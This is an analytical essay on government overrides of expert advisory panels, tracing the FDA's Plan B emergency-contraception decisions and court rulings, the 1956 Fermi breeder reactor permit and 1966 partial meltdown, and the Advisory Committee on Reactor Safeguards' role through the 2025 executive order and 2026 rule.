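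Their best evidence came from sworn testimony. Kweder said Janet Woodcock, then acting deputy commissioner, had told her the White House was involved in the refusal. Another senior reviewer, Florence Houn, testified that Woodcock had described the refusal as the only way to appease the administration's constituents. Jenkins said Galson had told him that he, Galson, had no choice and was not sure he could keep his job if he disagreed.

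The testimony described private conversations, and Galson had told GAO that nobody directed his decision. But the FDA produced nothing to rebut the testimony, and it invoked a legal privilege for internal deliberations to keep the plaintiffs from getting more. The timing also supported the plaintiffs, because the FDA had twice acted or promised to act when a nominee needed the Senate's approval.

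In March 2009 Korman ruled that the agency had acted in bad faith, citing its delays, White House pressure, the link to the confirmations and departures from normal procedure. He called the decision to go against the panel the "most glaring" departure. He also pointed to the appointment of panel members for ideological balance, signs that officials had decided before the reviews were complete, and the agency's refusal to extrapolate from older to younger users.

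The panel's vote was useful to the court because it was public and dated, and because it answered the question the FDA later relied on. The vote would have meant less if the agency had often ignored its panels on such applications. Korman slightly overstated the record when he wrote that the FDA had followed them on every switch application in a decade. GAO had found one other departure, the painkiller Aleve, which the FDA approved despite a negative vote after its maker made changes to meet the panel's objections.

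Korman used the vote as evidence of bad faith, but he did not order the FDA to follow it. He told the agency to allow sales to 17-year-olds within 30 days, because its own officials agreed that people of that age could use the drug safely. He sent the question of younger girls back to the FDA because a new president had nominated new leaders for the agency, and because he thought that scientists, not a judge, should decide whether children of 11 or 12 could use a hormonal drug without a prescription.

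### The health secretary overrules the FDA

The FDA took almost three years to reconsider. Meanwhile Teva, which had acquired Barr, applied to sell Plan B One-Step, a single pill with the same total dose, to all ages without a prescription. Its new studies focused on adolescents. Half of the participants in the label study were aged 12 to 14, and 83 to 96 percent of all participants understood each of the six main points.

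The FDA did not convene another panel, because the two products were so similar and the new data raised no controversy. Its scientists and its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, supported approval. On December 7, 2011, Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius ordered Hamburg to refuse the application. She argued that the studies did not cover every age at which a girl might use the drug. She noted that about 10 percent of girls can become pregnant by age 11, and that girls that young think and behave differently from older teenagers. President Obama endorsed her decision the next day.

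Sebelius overrode the agency, not an advisory committee, since no panel had voted on the new product. She was more open than the officials of 2004, signing a public memo and taking responsibility for it. An elected government can reasonably claim the final say on what children may buy, but she had presented the decision as a judgment about data, and Korman examined it as one in *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013).

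He found that the FDA had told Teva it need not enroll a minimum number of girls aged 11 to 13, because so few of them seek emergency contraception. This meant Sebelius had refused the drug for lack of data that the FDA had not required. Fewer than 3 percent of girls under 13 are sexually active, and Sebelius did not explain why worries about 11-year-olds should keep the drug from 15-year-olds.

The FDA did not treat other drugs the way it treated Plan B. It let shops sell the weight-loss drug Alli to anyone, with a label restricting it to adults, although teenagers were likely to want it and it could interfere with their growth. The agency also allows over-the-counter sales even though about 12 percent of Americans over 16 struggle to understand documents like a drug label.

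Korman also concluded that Sebelius's motives were "obviously political". He had weaker evidence for this than in 2009, because he had no testimony about her reasoning and relied partly on the approaching election and press reports. But his criticism of her stated reasons did not depend on her motives.

The judge doubted that the health secretary had the power to overrule the commissioner at all. Congress had made the secretary responsible for drug law "through the Commissioner", and earlier secretaries had delegated the authority to approve drugs. The government later dropped its appeal, so no higher court ruled on the question.

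### The second order

In April 2013 Korman ordered the FDA to make levonorgestrel emergency contraceptives available without a prescription, with no limits on age or place of sale, within 30 days. This time he did not send the question back to the agency. He wrote that it had delayed for twelve years since the petition, and he called the delay an "administrative agency filibuster".

The government resisted for two more months. On April 30 the FDA approved Plan B One-Step for buyers aged 15 and over, but only with proof of age and in stores with a pharmacy. The administration appealed the next day, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Federal Judge Approves Government’s Plan to Make Plan B One-Step Available* (2013). According to RAPS, Korman responded that returning the case to the FDA would be futile because the agency was "not the problem" and the secretary was.

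On June 5 an appeals court immediately lifted the limits on the older two-pill version but kept those on the one-pill version, Plan B One-Step, during the appeal. The two-pill product had only about 15 percent of the market, SCOTUSblog noted in *"Plan B" access ordered* (2013). The government then offered to lift all restrictions on Plan B One-Step instead, and Korman accepted. The FDA approved Plan B One-Step for everyone on June 20, and the government dropped its appeal in July, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Tummino v. Hamburg*.

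A girl who was 13 when the panel voted was by then in her twenties. Some of the girls who sued became old enough to buy the drug during the case, and the lawyers had to replace them with younger plaintiffs. Court review was slow partly because the law favors giving an agency another chance, which in 2009 led to nearly three more years of waiting and a second refusal. Court review also required people willing to sue without any commercial interest in the drug. Teva could have challenged Sebelius's decision in an appeals court but chose to keep negotiating with the FDA.

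## The Fermi breeder reactor, 1956: a permit issued over the safety committee's doubts

The judge in the Plan B case could use the panel's vote against the FDA because the vote was public. In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep its advisers' doubts private while it decided whether a group of utilities could build a new type of nuclear reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the commission's panel of outside experts on reactor safety, had written that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The commission issued a construction permit anyway, but the utilities would have to show that the reactor was safe before operating it.

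*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) reconstructs the dispute from the commission's internal records. Mazuzan and Walker were historians at the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but they write in the preface that the agency placed no restrictions on their conclusions, and they are often critical.

The commission had to promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from it. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted private companies to build the first power reactors, while Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build them, and 1956 was an election year. Some of the anger over the Lake Erie permit came from that dispute, but the safety questions did not depend on the dispute.

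### How a fast breeder works

A reactor gets its heat from a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium atoms release neutrons that split other atoms. Most power reactors use water to slow the neutrons. A fast breeder reactor keeps them fast and uses some of the spare neutrons to turn uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, into plutonium, which can. A breeder can therefore make at least as much fuel as it consumes.

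The Lake Erie design used liquid sodium as its coolant. Sodium carries heat well and stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, but it can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, led the Power Reactor Development Company, the group behind the project. He planned a 100-megawatt electric plant and named it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. American experience with breeders came mainly from a small test reactor in Idaho, Experimental Breeder Reactor-I (EBR-I).

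Engineers want a reactor's chain reaction to slow down as the core gets hotter, because the reactor then partly controls itself. Tests on EBR-I had shown that under certain conditions heat sped up the reaction. On November 29, 1955, scientists investigated this by raising the reactor's power while sharply reducing the coolant flow. They knew the core might melt and had planned a rapid shutdown, but the operator misunderstood a signal and lowered the control rods with a slow motor. The chief scientist noticed and hit the fast shutdown control, but part of the core had already melted. The incident took two seconds. Analysts later concluded that heat had bent the fuel rods in a way that sped up the reaction.

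### The letter of June 6, 1956

The safeguards committee met on June 3, 1956 to consider the company's application, and its chairman, Rogers McCullough, sent its conclusions to the commission three days later. The committee knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe, but it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The company hoped to start operating in 1959 or 1960. The committee doubted that enough evidence would exist by then unless the commission expanded its own research. Even with more research, it found it "impossible to say" whether there would be enough.

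The committee's main technical worry was that the new reactor might speed up when hot, as EBR-I had in Idaho. The cause of the Idaho accident was not yet clear, so the committee could not rule out the same fault in the new design. It also wanted evidence that the steel building around the reactor would hold if the core melted, because molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction violently. In March a physicist on the company's team had calculated that one hypothetical accident would release as much energy as five tons of TNT, but he had not yet worked out the figures for two others.

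The commission was planning a larger test reactor in Idaho, EBR-II. The committee called it the only program that could provide experience with a similar reactor before the Lake Erie plant started. If other research could not show that the containment would hold, the committee wanted the commission to turn EBR-II into a true prototype.

All the members endorsed the letter, but it was a compromise. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who chaired the subcommittee on fast reactors, told commission staff on June 21 that members disagreed about how likely the research was to provide the missing assurance. He put his own confidence at "about 95%" and said some members' was "as low as 50%". He described himself as one of an optimistic minority, so the figures presumably measure confidence that the research would succeed. Some members wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed.

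Brooks did not know whether the commission should issue the permit. In a letter a few days after the meeting, he wrote that the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard, and that the commissioners should then decide "what probability of an accident they are willing to accept", taking into account the project's national importance. His letter makes a good case for a panel that only advises. Such a panel works only if the officials understand the risk and someone can hold them to account for accepting it.

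In another letter, Brooks added a worry that he thought the meeting had neglected. New technologies, he wrote, nearly always produce "serious surprises which were not anticipated by the designers", many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety. Experiments could answer the questions engineers had already thought of, and Brooks was confident they would settle the ones about heat and melting, but the purpose of a prototype was to reveal the problems nobody had thought of.

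### The commission tries to keep the letter private

On June 28, Strauss told a House appropriations subcommittee that the company would break ground on August 8 and that he would attend the ceremony. He was answering complaints that private industry was moving too slowly. But his agency had not yet decided whether to allow construction.

The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the safeguards committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee. He was trying to restore money for reactor research, which the subcommittee had cut from $55 million to $15 million. He also described the conclusions to Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Anderson recalled in his memoirs that Murray feared the commission would ignore the warning and grant the permit. Murray and Strauss were personal enemies, which may have influenced Murray.

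Anderson asked for the full letter. The commissioners sent it, but asked the Joint Committee to treat it as "administratively confidential", and the Joint Committee sent it back. The governor of Michigan also asked for a copy, and the commission refused.

The commission's officials thought that experts would be less frank if they expected publication. Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, also argued that outsiders would misread the letter, because his staff and the committee normally went back and forth until both were satisfied. These arguments are reasonable for drafts but much weaker for a finished report on a hazard near two large cities, particularly since Price had given the company a copy in mid-June. The company could study the committee's objections and revise its application while the state's governor could not see them. When the commissioners learned in the fall that the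 company had a copy, they released the letter and admitted that their request for confidentiality "was a mistake".

### Permission to build

In July the company amended its application and promised to do many of the experiments the committee had asked for. The commission's staff recommended a permit. They accepted that current information could not assure safe operation, but thought there was good reason to expect that research would solve the problems. Price told the commissioners that everyone agreed on what the safety problems were and differed only in how optimistic they were about solving them.

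The commissioners voted on August 1. Murray asked McCullough whether the committee's views had changed since June, and McCullough said no. Murray then voted against the permit, and Strauss, Willard Libby and Harold Vance voted for it. The fifth commissioner, John von Neumann, was seriously ill. Vance acknowledged that the commission would not ordinarily allow construction until it was satisfied about safety, but he thought waiting would delay an important program. He insisted on calling the permit "conditional". Murray asked the others to mention the split vote in the press release, and they refused.

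The commission issued the permit on August 4, four days before the ground-breaking. Its rules would have let it hold a hearing first, or announce the permit and allow 15 days for objections. The staff did not mention either option at the meeting.

### Whether the commission defied its advisers

A week after the vote, McCullough told his colleagues that "the Commission has not gone against the advice of the Committee". The commission had tied its own research program to the project, and the company could not operate the reactor until that research had produced results. He called this "temporarily a happy solution".

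He had a strong case, because the committee had written about whether the reactor could operate safely, and the commission had not allowed it to operate. The committee had asked for more research, which both the company and the government had promised. By the definition used for the drug cases, the permit was probably not an override, because the committee never voted on whether construction should begin.

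But under the commission's own rules, the question was closer than McCullough suggested. To issue a provisional permit, the commission needed enough information to provide "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could operate at the proposed site without undue risk to the public. The committee had just written that there was not enough information to give assurance about this reactor at this site. Both could be true only if a commissioner could have reasonable assurance about a type of reactor but not about the actual one, or if "reasonable assurance" meant that somebody would probably solve the problems in time. The second was the commission's real position, and committee members disagreed about how probable a timely solution was.

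### Three unions go to court

On August 31, 1956, three labor unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the commission to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. Anderson had encouraged the head of the auto workers' union, Walter Reuther, to intervene. The unions supported nuclear power in general but wanted the government rather than private utilities to develop it.

The commission agreed to a hearing but let construction continue. In December, Price told commission employees not to testify voluntarily except for the agency, and warned outside consultants that doing so might break conflict-of-interest laws. The commission later said he had meant something narrower, but by then the hearing had begun. No nuclear expert volunteered to testify for the unions.

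Their lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, made his case largely by cross-examining members of the safeguards committee. McCullough, Brooks and two others testified that research had progressed, but all four stood by the letter. The company's best-known consultant, the physicist Hans Bethe, argued that low-power tests would reveal any instability long before it became dangerous. Manson Benedict, one of the committee's more cautious members, agreed in principle but thought the company should not run such tests on the Lake Erie reactor until researchers knew what had gone wrong at EBR-I.

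While the hearing was under way, the commission announced a contract to give the project up to $4.45 million in research and other services. It insisted that the contract did not prejudge the licensing decision. Congress's Joint Committee was unconvinced and directed the first year's money to breeder research in government laboratories instead.

The commission upheld the permit in December 1958 and again, after the unions objected, in May 1959. It said it would demand greater assurance before licensing the reactor to operate. In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled 2 to 1 that the permit was illegal, because the commission had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation. The company obtained a stay of the ruling and kept building.

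### The Supreme Court's ruling, and the money already spent

In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 7 to 2, without deciding whether the reactor was safe. Justice William Brennan wrote that Congress had planned a process in which a company first needed a permit to build and then a license to operate, and that the commission could wait until the second step to make a definitive finding on safety. He reasoned that reactor technology was changing quickly and that engineers might solve a problem during construction. Congress's Joint Committee had also known of the practice for years and had never proposed changing it.

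The unions argued that the commission would be reluctant to turn down a finished plant, so its second decision would not be free. Brennan answered that the company had knowingly risked its investment, and that the commission was "absolutely denied any authority to consider this investment" when it ruled on the license. The remaining protections he listed included a public report from the safeguards committee, a hearing, and court review.

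Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, thought this unrealistic. Once a company has spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He saw a danger beyond sympathy for investors: "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

Brennan was probably right about the law, but Douglas better understood the officials. A rule against considering the money already spent is hard to enforce, since an official who wants to save a plant can find the evidence for its safety a little more convincing. The same agency had chosen the project, agreed to support its research and defended it against the unions for nearly five years. The company had estimated in 1957 that the project would cost $43.2 million. The pressure eased somewhat because none of the commissioners who had voted on the permit in 1956 was still in office when the reactor was ready.

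The company also needed more than one later approval. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1962) followed a review of an application to run at no more than 1 megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of the intended power. According to Costello (1969), an engineer at the firm that designed the reactor, in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, the first chain reaction took place in August 1963. The company tested the reactor below 1 megawatt until the end of 1965, when it received a license for 200 megawatts. It then raised the power in steps, reaching 100 megawatts in July 1966. This sequence shows that an agency can divide the decision to let a plant operate into smaller ones, so that it does not have to choose between full operation and an abandoned plant. It does not show that the commission gave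 in to pressure when it granted the licenses, because research could have answered the earlier doubts.

### October 1966: the surprise

On October 5, 1966, radiation alarms sounded as operators were raising the power, and they shut the reactor down. Two fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) had partly melted. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, puts the damage at nearly 40 percent of one assembly and about 25 percent of the other. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as reported by Michigan News Source, nobody was hurt and no elevated radiation escaped from the plant.

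The cause was a loose piece of metal. Sodium entered the bottom of the reactor vessel, where a steel cone helped turn it upward through the core. Late in construction, engineers had screwed thin plates of zirconium onto the cone as an extra safety measure. If the coolant stopped flowing and the core melted, the plates, which had a higher melting point than steel, would help spread the molten fuel so it could cool. Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, dates the addition to 1959, three years after the committee's letter.

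The flowing sodium apparently tore two of the plates off their screws. One of them lodged under the core and, according to tests and calculations after the accident, blocked about 97 percent of the coolant to the two assemblies. Investigators removed one plate in March 1968 and found the second later, when they drained the vessel. Costello thought the second was more likely to have caused the blockage because it had a broader flat surface.

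The plates were added to make a meltdown less dangerous, but they caused one. Engineers later concluded that the reactor had not needed them, because the accident they were meant for, a complete loss of coolant flow, could not happen.

The accident closely matched Brooks's 1956 warning. The committee and the company had concentrated on how the reactor would behave when hot and whether the building could contain a melted core, but the fuel melted because of some screws. Brooks had been confident that research would resolve the known questions, and the accident does not contradict that.

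A prototype might not have prevented the meltdown. The plates were a late addition, and a test reactor in Idaho would have revealed the weakness only if engineers had fitted it with the same plates in the same way. But with a prototype, some of the early unexpected problems would have happened at a remote site instead of near Detroit. Deferring the safety finding suits problems that engineers can list in advance and study during construction. Its main weakness is that some faults appear only when the reactor runs, after the company has already built on the site it chose.

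In June 1966 the reactor's operators noticed that the sodium leaving some assemblies was 20 to 25 percent hotter than expected, and in August it was 40 to 47 percent hotter. They shut the reactor down and rearranged fuel assemblies to even out the temperatures, but did not find the cause. Lochbaum argues that a proper investigation that summer could have prevented the meltdown.

One accident that harmed nobody cannot show whether the commission was right to accept the risk in 1956. The reactor's other safeguards worked, as the commission had expected, but the fuel still melted. In December 1969 the committee's chairman, Hanauer, wrote to the commission that the repaired reactor could resume operation at up to 200 megawatts of heat "without undue risk" (Hanauer, 1969), and the company later restarted it.

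### The 1957 law

Congress changed the rules long before the courts finished with the case. After the vote on the permit, Anderson ordered a study of how the commission licensed reactors. His staff considered whether to require hearings and published safety reports, and whether to separate the commission's regulatory work from its promotional work.

The commission opposed all three changes, though it reorganized some of its procedures in the hope of avoiding a law. Its general manager, Kenneth Fields, argued in October 1956 that reports from a purely advisory committee should stay private. If the committee's opinion was in effect going to decide which reactors got licenses, he thought Congress should establish the committee by law. McCullough opposed giving copies of the reports even to the Joint Committee. When he consulted the other members, they agreed to release the ones it had asked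 for, though most did not want this to become routine.

In March 1957 Anderson introduced a bill to establish the committee in law, with up to 15 members, and require it to review every application for a power reactor. The commission would have to publish the committee's reports and hold a public hearing on each application. Anderson then had these provisions added to the Price-Anderson bill, which capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident and had the government cover damages beyond what private insurers would pay. General Electric had told Congress it would stop work on a large reactor in Illinois without the Price-Anderson bill. The commission badly wanted the bill, so it reluctantly accepted Anderson's additions.

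Representative Chet Holifield of California tried to go further with an amendment that would have forbidden the commission to license a reactor after an adverse report from the committee. He said it "would give the Reactor Committee some teeth". The commission could still have refused a reactor that the committee favored.

The 1956 letter shows a difficulty with Holifield's rule. The committee had not clearly said yes or no. It had described what was missing, and its members disagreed widely about whether anyone could supply it in time. Under the rule, somebody would have had to decide whether the letter was adverse. Members who knew that their words could stop a $43 million project might also have written more cautiously, or argued longer before agreeing on a letter. But they would have had to say plainly whether construction should begin, the question that Brooks left to the commission.

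The House rejected the amendment overwhelmingly, and President Eisenhower signed the rest of the bill into law on September 2, 1957. The committee still could not block a license, but the commission could no longer keep the committee's reports secret.

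## The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards from 1957 to 2026

The 1957 law required the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) to review every application for a power reactor but gave it no veto. Over the following decades, the committee often influenced designs most before the commissioners voted on them. Since May 2025, the government has been reducing what the committee reviews, and a House bill would reduce it further.

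### How the committee works without a veto

The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee is independent of the agency's staff and reports directly to the commissioners, who appoint its members. Most members serve part-time and are engineers and scientists with careers in universities, national laboratories or industry. Its duties include reviewing every request to build or run the kinds of nuclear plant that the Atomic Energy Act lists, according to an NRC notice renewing its charter.

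A review usually starts with a subcommittee of members who know the subject. They question the company's engineers and then the NRC staff who evaluated the application. The committee's own support staff arrange these exchanges and prepare members for the technical discussion. The full committee then writes a letter to the NRC's chairman, and members who disagree can attach their own comments. The agency's senior staff reply in writing to say which recommendations they accept.

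The commissioners may ignore the committee's advice. The committee has influence mostly because a company cannot get its license until the committee has reported. If members ask a question that the engineers cannot answer, it is often quicker for the company to run another calculation or change a component than to argue. A critical letter also becomes part of the public record, and opponents can quote it at a hearing, as the unions did in the Fermi case.

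FDA panels have less room for this kind of influence, because a drug company can't change the results of a finished trial after a panel criticizes them, while a reactor company can redesign a valve. If the company fixes a fault during the review, the committee's final letter will be favorable and the commissioners will agree with it, even though the committee changed the reactor. Agreement rates are therefore an even poorer measure of influence for the ACRS than for the FDA's panels.

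The NRC has also had a limited duty to explain. When the committee recommended a new regulation, the commissioners had to respond formally within 90 days.

### The warning of 1966

In the mid-1960s, American utilities began ordering many more reactors than anyone had expected. Walker (1992) calls this the "great bandwagon market" in *Containing the Atom*, an official but independent history. Walker notes that the Atomic Energy Commission gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and to promoting nuclear power rather than to regulating it.

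The new reactors were several times larger than those already running, which weakened regulators' assumption that the containment, the strong building around the reactor, would hold even if the fuel melted. Fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because its radioactive material goes on decaying. Without cooling, a large core might produce enough heat to melt through its steel vessel and then through the floor of the building. Engineers called this the "China syndrome".

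The committee first raised a related danger, a sudden failure of the thick steel pressure vessel that holds the core and its cooling water. Emergency cooling would be useless if the vessel burst, and the fragments could break the containment. In November 1965 the committee wrote to the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg. It thought such a failure very unlikely, but it wanted better standards for making and inspecting vessels, and it wanted designers to look for ways to limit the consequences. Stricter standards followed over the next few years, but American manufacturers did not build power reactors that could survive a burst vessel.

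The committee took up core melting the next year, while reviewing two large plants, Dresden 3 in Illinois and Indian Point 2 near New York City. It prepared a general letter warning about the problem and urging protection against it in future reactors. Commission officials persuaded the committee not to send the letter as drafted. Instead, the commission set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the committee pressed for stronger emergency cooling in the plants it was reviewing.

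Ergen's group reported in October 1967. It considered a meltdown improbable and thought emergency cooling systems would work, but it accepted that a molten core could breach the containment building. The safety of a large reactor therefore depended on preventing a meltdown.

The committee got better cooling systems out of this bargain, which probably did more for safety than a letter alone would have. But it gave up a public warning when utilities were committing to dozens of large plants. The 1957 law barred the commission from keeping the committee's reports secret, but such a rule doesn't cover advice that a panel agrees not to give, so officials who feared a report had a reason to intervene before the committee finished it.

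Later accidents partly supported both sides. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half the core melted after operators cut back the emergency cooling water. The committee had been right to treat a meltdown in a large reactor as a realistic danger. But the vessel held, and the containment kept in nearly all the radioactive material. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, where cooling was lost for much longer, molten fuel escaped from the vessels of three reactors.

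### Filtered vents after Fukushima

The damaged reactors at Fukushima had small containments, in which pressure rises quickly during an accident. Operators may have to vent gas to keep the containment from bursting, and at Fukushima they struggled to open the vents. In March 2012 the NRC ordered the owners of 31 American reactors with similar containments to install reliable vents. It did not decide whether the vents also needed filters, which trap most of the radioactive particles in the gas. Several European countries already used such filters.

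In November 2012 the NRC's staff gave the commissioners four options:

- leave the March order as it was;
- require vents that would still work after the core had melted;
- require those vents to have filters as well;
- set a performance standard, and let each owner meet it with filters, water sprays, flooding or some combination.

The staff recommended filters, but acknowledged that their cost-benefit estimates alone did not justify the recommendation. They relied partly on the value of an extra layer of protection when so much about severe accidents was uncertain.

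The committee, which had reviewed a draft, preferred the performance standard. Water sprayed into the containment can both cool molten fuel and wash radioactive particles out of the gas, while a filter does not cool the fuel. That preference put the committee closer to the industry, which also wanted flexibility, than to the staff.

In March 2013 the commissioners chose the second option. They required vents that could withstand a severe accident and left filters and the alternatives to a longer rulemaking. The chairman, Allison Macfarlane, had favored requiring filters. The commissioners ended the rulemaking in August 2015, after the staff found in further analysis that the additional measures would reduce risk only slightly, so the NRC never required filters.

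The commissioners clearly rejected their staff's advice in 2013, but they overrode the committee at most in part, since they postponed its preferred option and dropped it two years later because of new analysis. The committee's letter probably made it easier to turn down the staff, because independent experts had also doubted that filters were the best answer. An outside panel is not always the most cautious party, and officials can use its advice to justify a weaker rule than either the panel or the staff wanted.

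### NuScale and the diluted water

At the end of 2016, NuScale Power asked the NRC to certify a small reactor that needs no pumps to cool its core. The core heats water, which rises through a central pipe, the riser, and passes its heat to steam generators. The water then sinks through an outer channel, the downcomer, back to the core. In an emergency, valves open and let steam out of the vessel into a steel containment that stands in a pool of water. The steam condenses on the containment's cold wall, and the water flows back to the core.

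The committee saw a problem with the boron that NuScale dissolves in the cooling water to absorb neutrons and restrain the chain reaction. When water boils, most of the boron stays behind, so the condensed water would contain very little. That water could collect in the containment and the downcomer. If enough of it then entered the core at once, it could restart the chain reaction in a reactor that had shut down, and might damage the fuel.

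Committee members pressed NuScale on this in early 2020, about three years into the staff's review. The company responded by adding small holes to the riser so that boron-rich water would keep mixing with the water in the downcomer. In its final letter, in July 2020, the committee supported certification but warned that operators who tried to refill the vessel after an accident might push diluted water into the core. A company applying to build a plant would still need to show that operators could recover safely. The staff finished their safety review the following month, and the certification took effect in 2023. NuScale's later, more powerful version adds boron to the emergency cooling water.

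The NRC's commissioners never had to choose between the committee and NuScale, because the company changed the reactor first. The committee found an important weakness in a design that the staff had been studying for years, which is good evidence that its review was worthwhile. But NuScale's reactor was new in almost every respect, so the episode is much less useful for judging whether the committee needs to examine an old plant whose owner wants to run it for another 20 years.

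### The critics' case, and the reply

Critics argue that the committee was essential in 1957, when the government had few reactor experts, but now largely repeats the work of a capable agency. *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, a leaflet from the office of Rep. Harshbarger, the Tennessee Republican behind the House bill, says the committee reviews nearly every licensing application on top of the NRC's own process. It warns that uniform review could become a bottleneck for new designs, and that members spend their limited time on questions the agency has already settled.

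Some supporters of independent review also wanted a narrower role for the committee. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), a think tank that favors advanced reactors, urged the commissioners to direct the committee toward novel and safety-significant issues. It also asked the committee to merge duplicate subcommittee and full committee meetings.

The available figures on cost support only part of this case. Gayed (2026) welcomes the cuts in the investment newsletter *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* and reports the NRC's estimates. Dropping the committee's review of a license renewal would save 87.5 hours of work, about two weeks of one person's time, and $23,000 in travel. Across the 85 renewals that the NRC expects, the savings would be roughly 7,400 hours and $2 million. The agency expects to save almost ten times as many hours, 73,100, by cutting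 the committee's review of the NRC's safety research, which takes place every three years and does not hold up any company's license.

Hours of work do not measure delay, however, because a company may wait weeks for a committee meeting that takes only a day. Gayed argues that each additional round of review added months, but he gives no figures for this delay, which is the measure that matters most to the critics' case.

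The main argument for the committee is that its review is useful because it repeats the staff's. NRC staff spend years with an applicant and may come to share its assumptions, much as the FDA's neurologists helped build the case for aducanumab before they judged it. Outsiders who arrive late are more likely to ask basic questions that everyone else has stopped asking. This works only if they are free to examine matters the staff consider settled.

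The NRC may also have less spare expertise than its critics assume. In *How the NRC lost its independence*, Camacho (2026) reported for E&E News that the agency had lost more than 10 percent of its staff in a year while applications for new kinds of reactor were increasing. President Trump had also fired a Democratic commissioner, and the White House now reviews the agency's draft rules. Judi Greenwald, who runs the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, complained that the administration was adding White House review while "cutting short the industry, stakeholder and expert opportunity for input". She was speaking about the overhaul in general. Her organization had proposed narrowing the committee's work three years earlier, so its complaint is hard to dismiss as a defense of the old system.

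### Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the NRC, on May 23, 2025. Most of it concerns faster licensing, including 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs and a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations. According to the NRC's *731st Special Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2025), Section 4(b) requires the agency to reduce the committee's functions to the legal minimum and requires reviews of permits and licenses to focus on issues that are "truly novel and noteworthy".

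A president cannot repeal a statute, so the committee must still report on new reactors and proposed safety standards. But the order could remove the work that the NRC had added over the years by regulation or habit. According to its minutes, the committee put the order into effect in June 2025. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Summary Report and Certified Minutes* (2026) records that in April 2026 the committee's work was still confined to functions the statute requires.

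The committee's work on new regulations has also become less open. A separate order in February 2025 required independent agencies to submit significant rules for White House review. Camacho found that the public now sees a draft only after the NRC and the White House have agreed on it. The NRC's *ACRS Procedures for Meetings* explains that the agency revised the rules for subcommittee meetings to accommodate that order. Most of the committee's meetings are still open to the public, but when it reviewed a proposed overhaul of reactor licensing, oversight and siting, its subcommittee met in closed session first. In a letter of July 24, 2026, the committee supported the proposal "at a high level" and offered detailed comments.

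Two Democrats who oversee the agency's budget, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, asked for more of that record in September 2026, in a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published. They counted 27 rulemakings under the order. They asked what part the advisory committee had played in them, and requested all of its letters on the changes and the staff's responses.

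### The rule of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, the NRC announced a regulation to make the narrower role permanent. The NRC's *Rulemaking Dockets for 2025* lists it as "Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions", and the agency published it in the Federal Register on November 17. It is a direct final rule, which agencies use when they expect no serious opposition. The NRC skips the usual proposal, and the rule takes effect unless the agency receives significant adverse comments.

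The rule had not taken effect by early December. Gayed reports that comments close on December 17 and that the rule will otherwise take effect on February 1, 2027.

The new rule's most concrete change is to license renewals. American reactors start with 40-year licenses, which the NRC can extend by 20 years at a time. The agency's regulations required the committee to review every renewal, although the Atomic Energy Act doesn't. The rule deletes that requirement, along with similar ones for renewing design certifications and approvals of reactor sites. The commissioners can still ask for advice on an unusual case.

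The rule also limits the committee's reports on new reactors to the parts of a reactor that matter to safety. It excludes emergency planning outside the plant, physical security and routine radiation protection. For reactors built in factories, the committee would review the design when the manufacturer applies for its license, so that it does not examine the same questions again at each site.

Gayed also lists the committee's power to start its own studies and the 90-day deadline among the things the rule cuts back. These changes would save little time for any applicant, but they could matter more than the renewals. In 1965 the committee wrote to Seaborg about a danger common to all large reactors, though no single application required it to. Under the new rule, the committee would need the commissioners' approval to study such a danger.

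The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule focuses the committee's expertise "where it matters most", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also welcomed the rule and said it reflected the committee's mission. His support is some evidence in its favor, since he knows how members spend their time. The rule is a sensible way to use a small group of part-time experts, provided that somebody can tell in advance which issues are novel and significant. That can be hard, as it was with the Fermi reactor, where fuel melted because of a loose plate that nobody had thought important.

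### The House bill

The rule leaves the committee's review of new reactors in place because only Congress can remove it. The *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), which Representative Diana Harshbarger introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would have the committee review applications for licenses or license amendments only "if the Commission specifically requests" it.

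| Committee's work | Before May 2025 | Under the November 2026 rule | Under the House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for new power reactors | Required | Required, with a narrower scope | Only if the commissioners ask |
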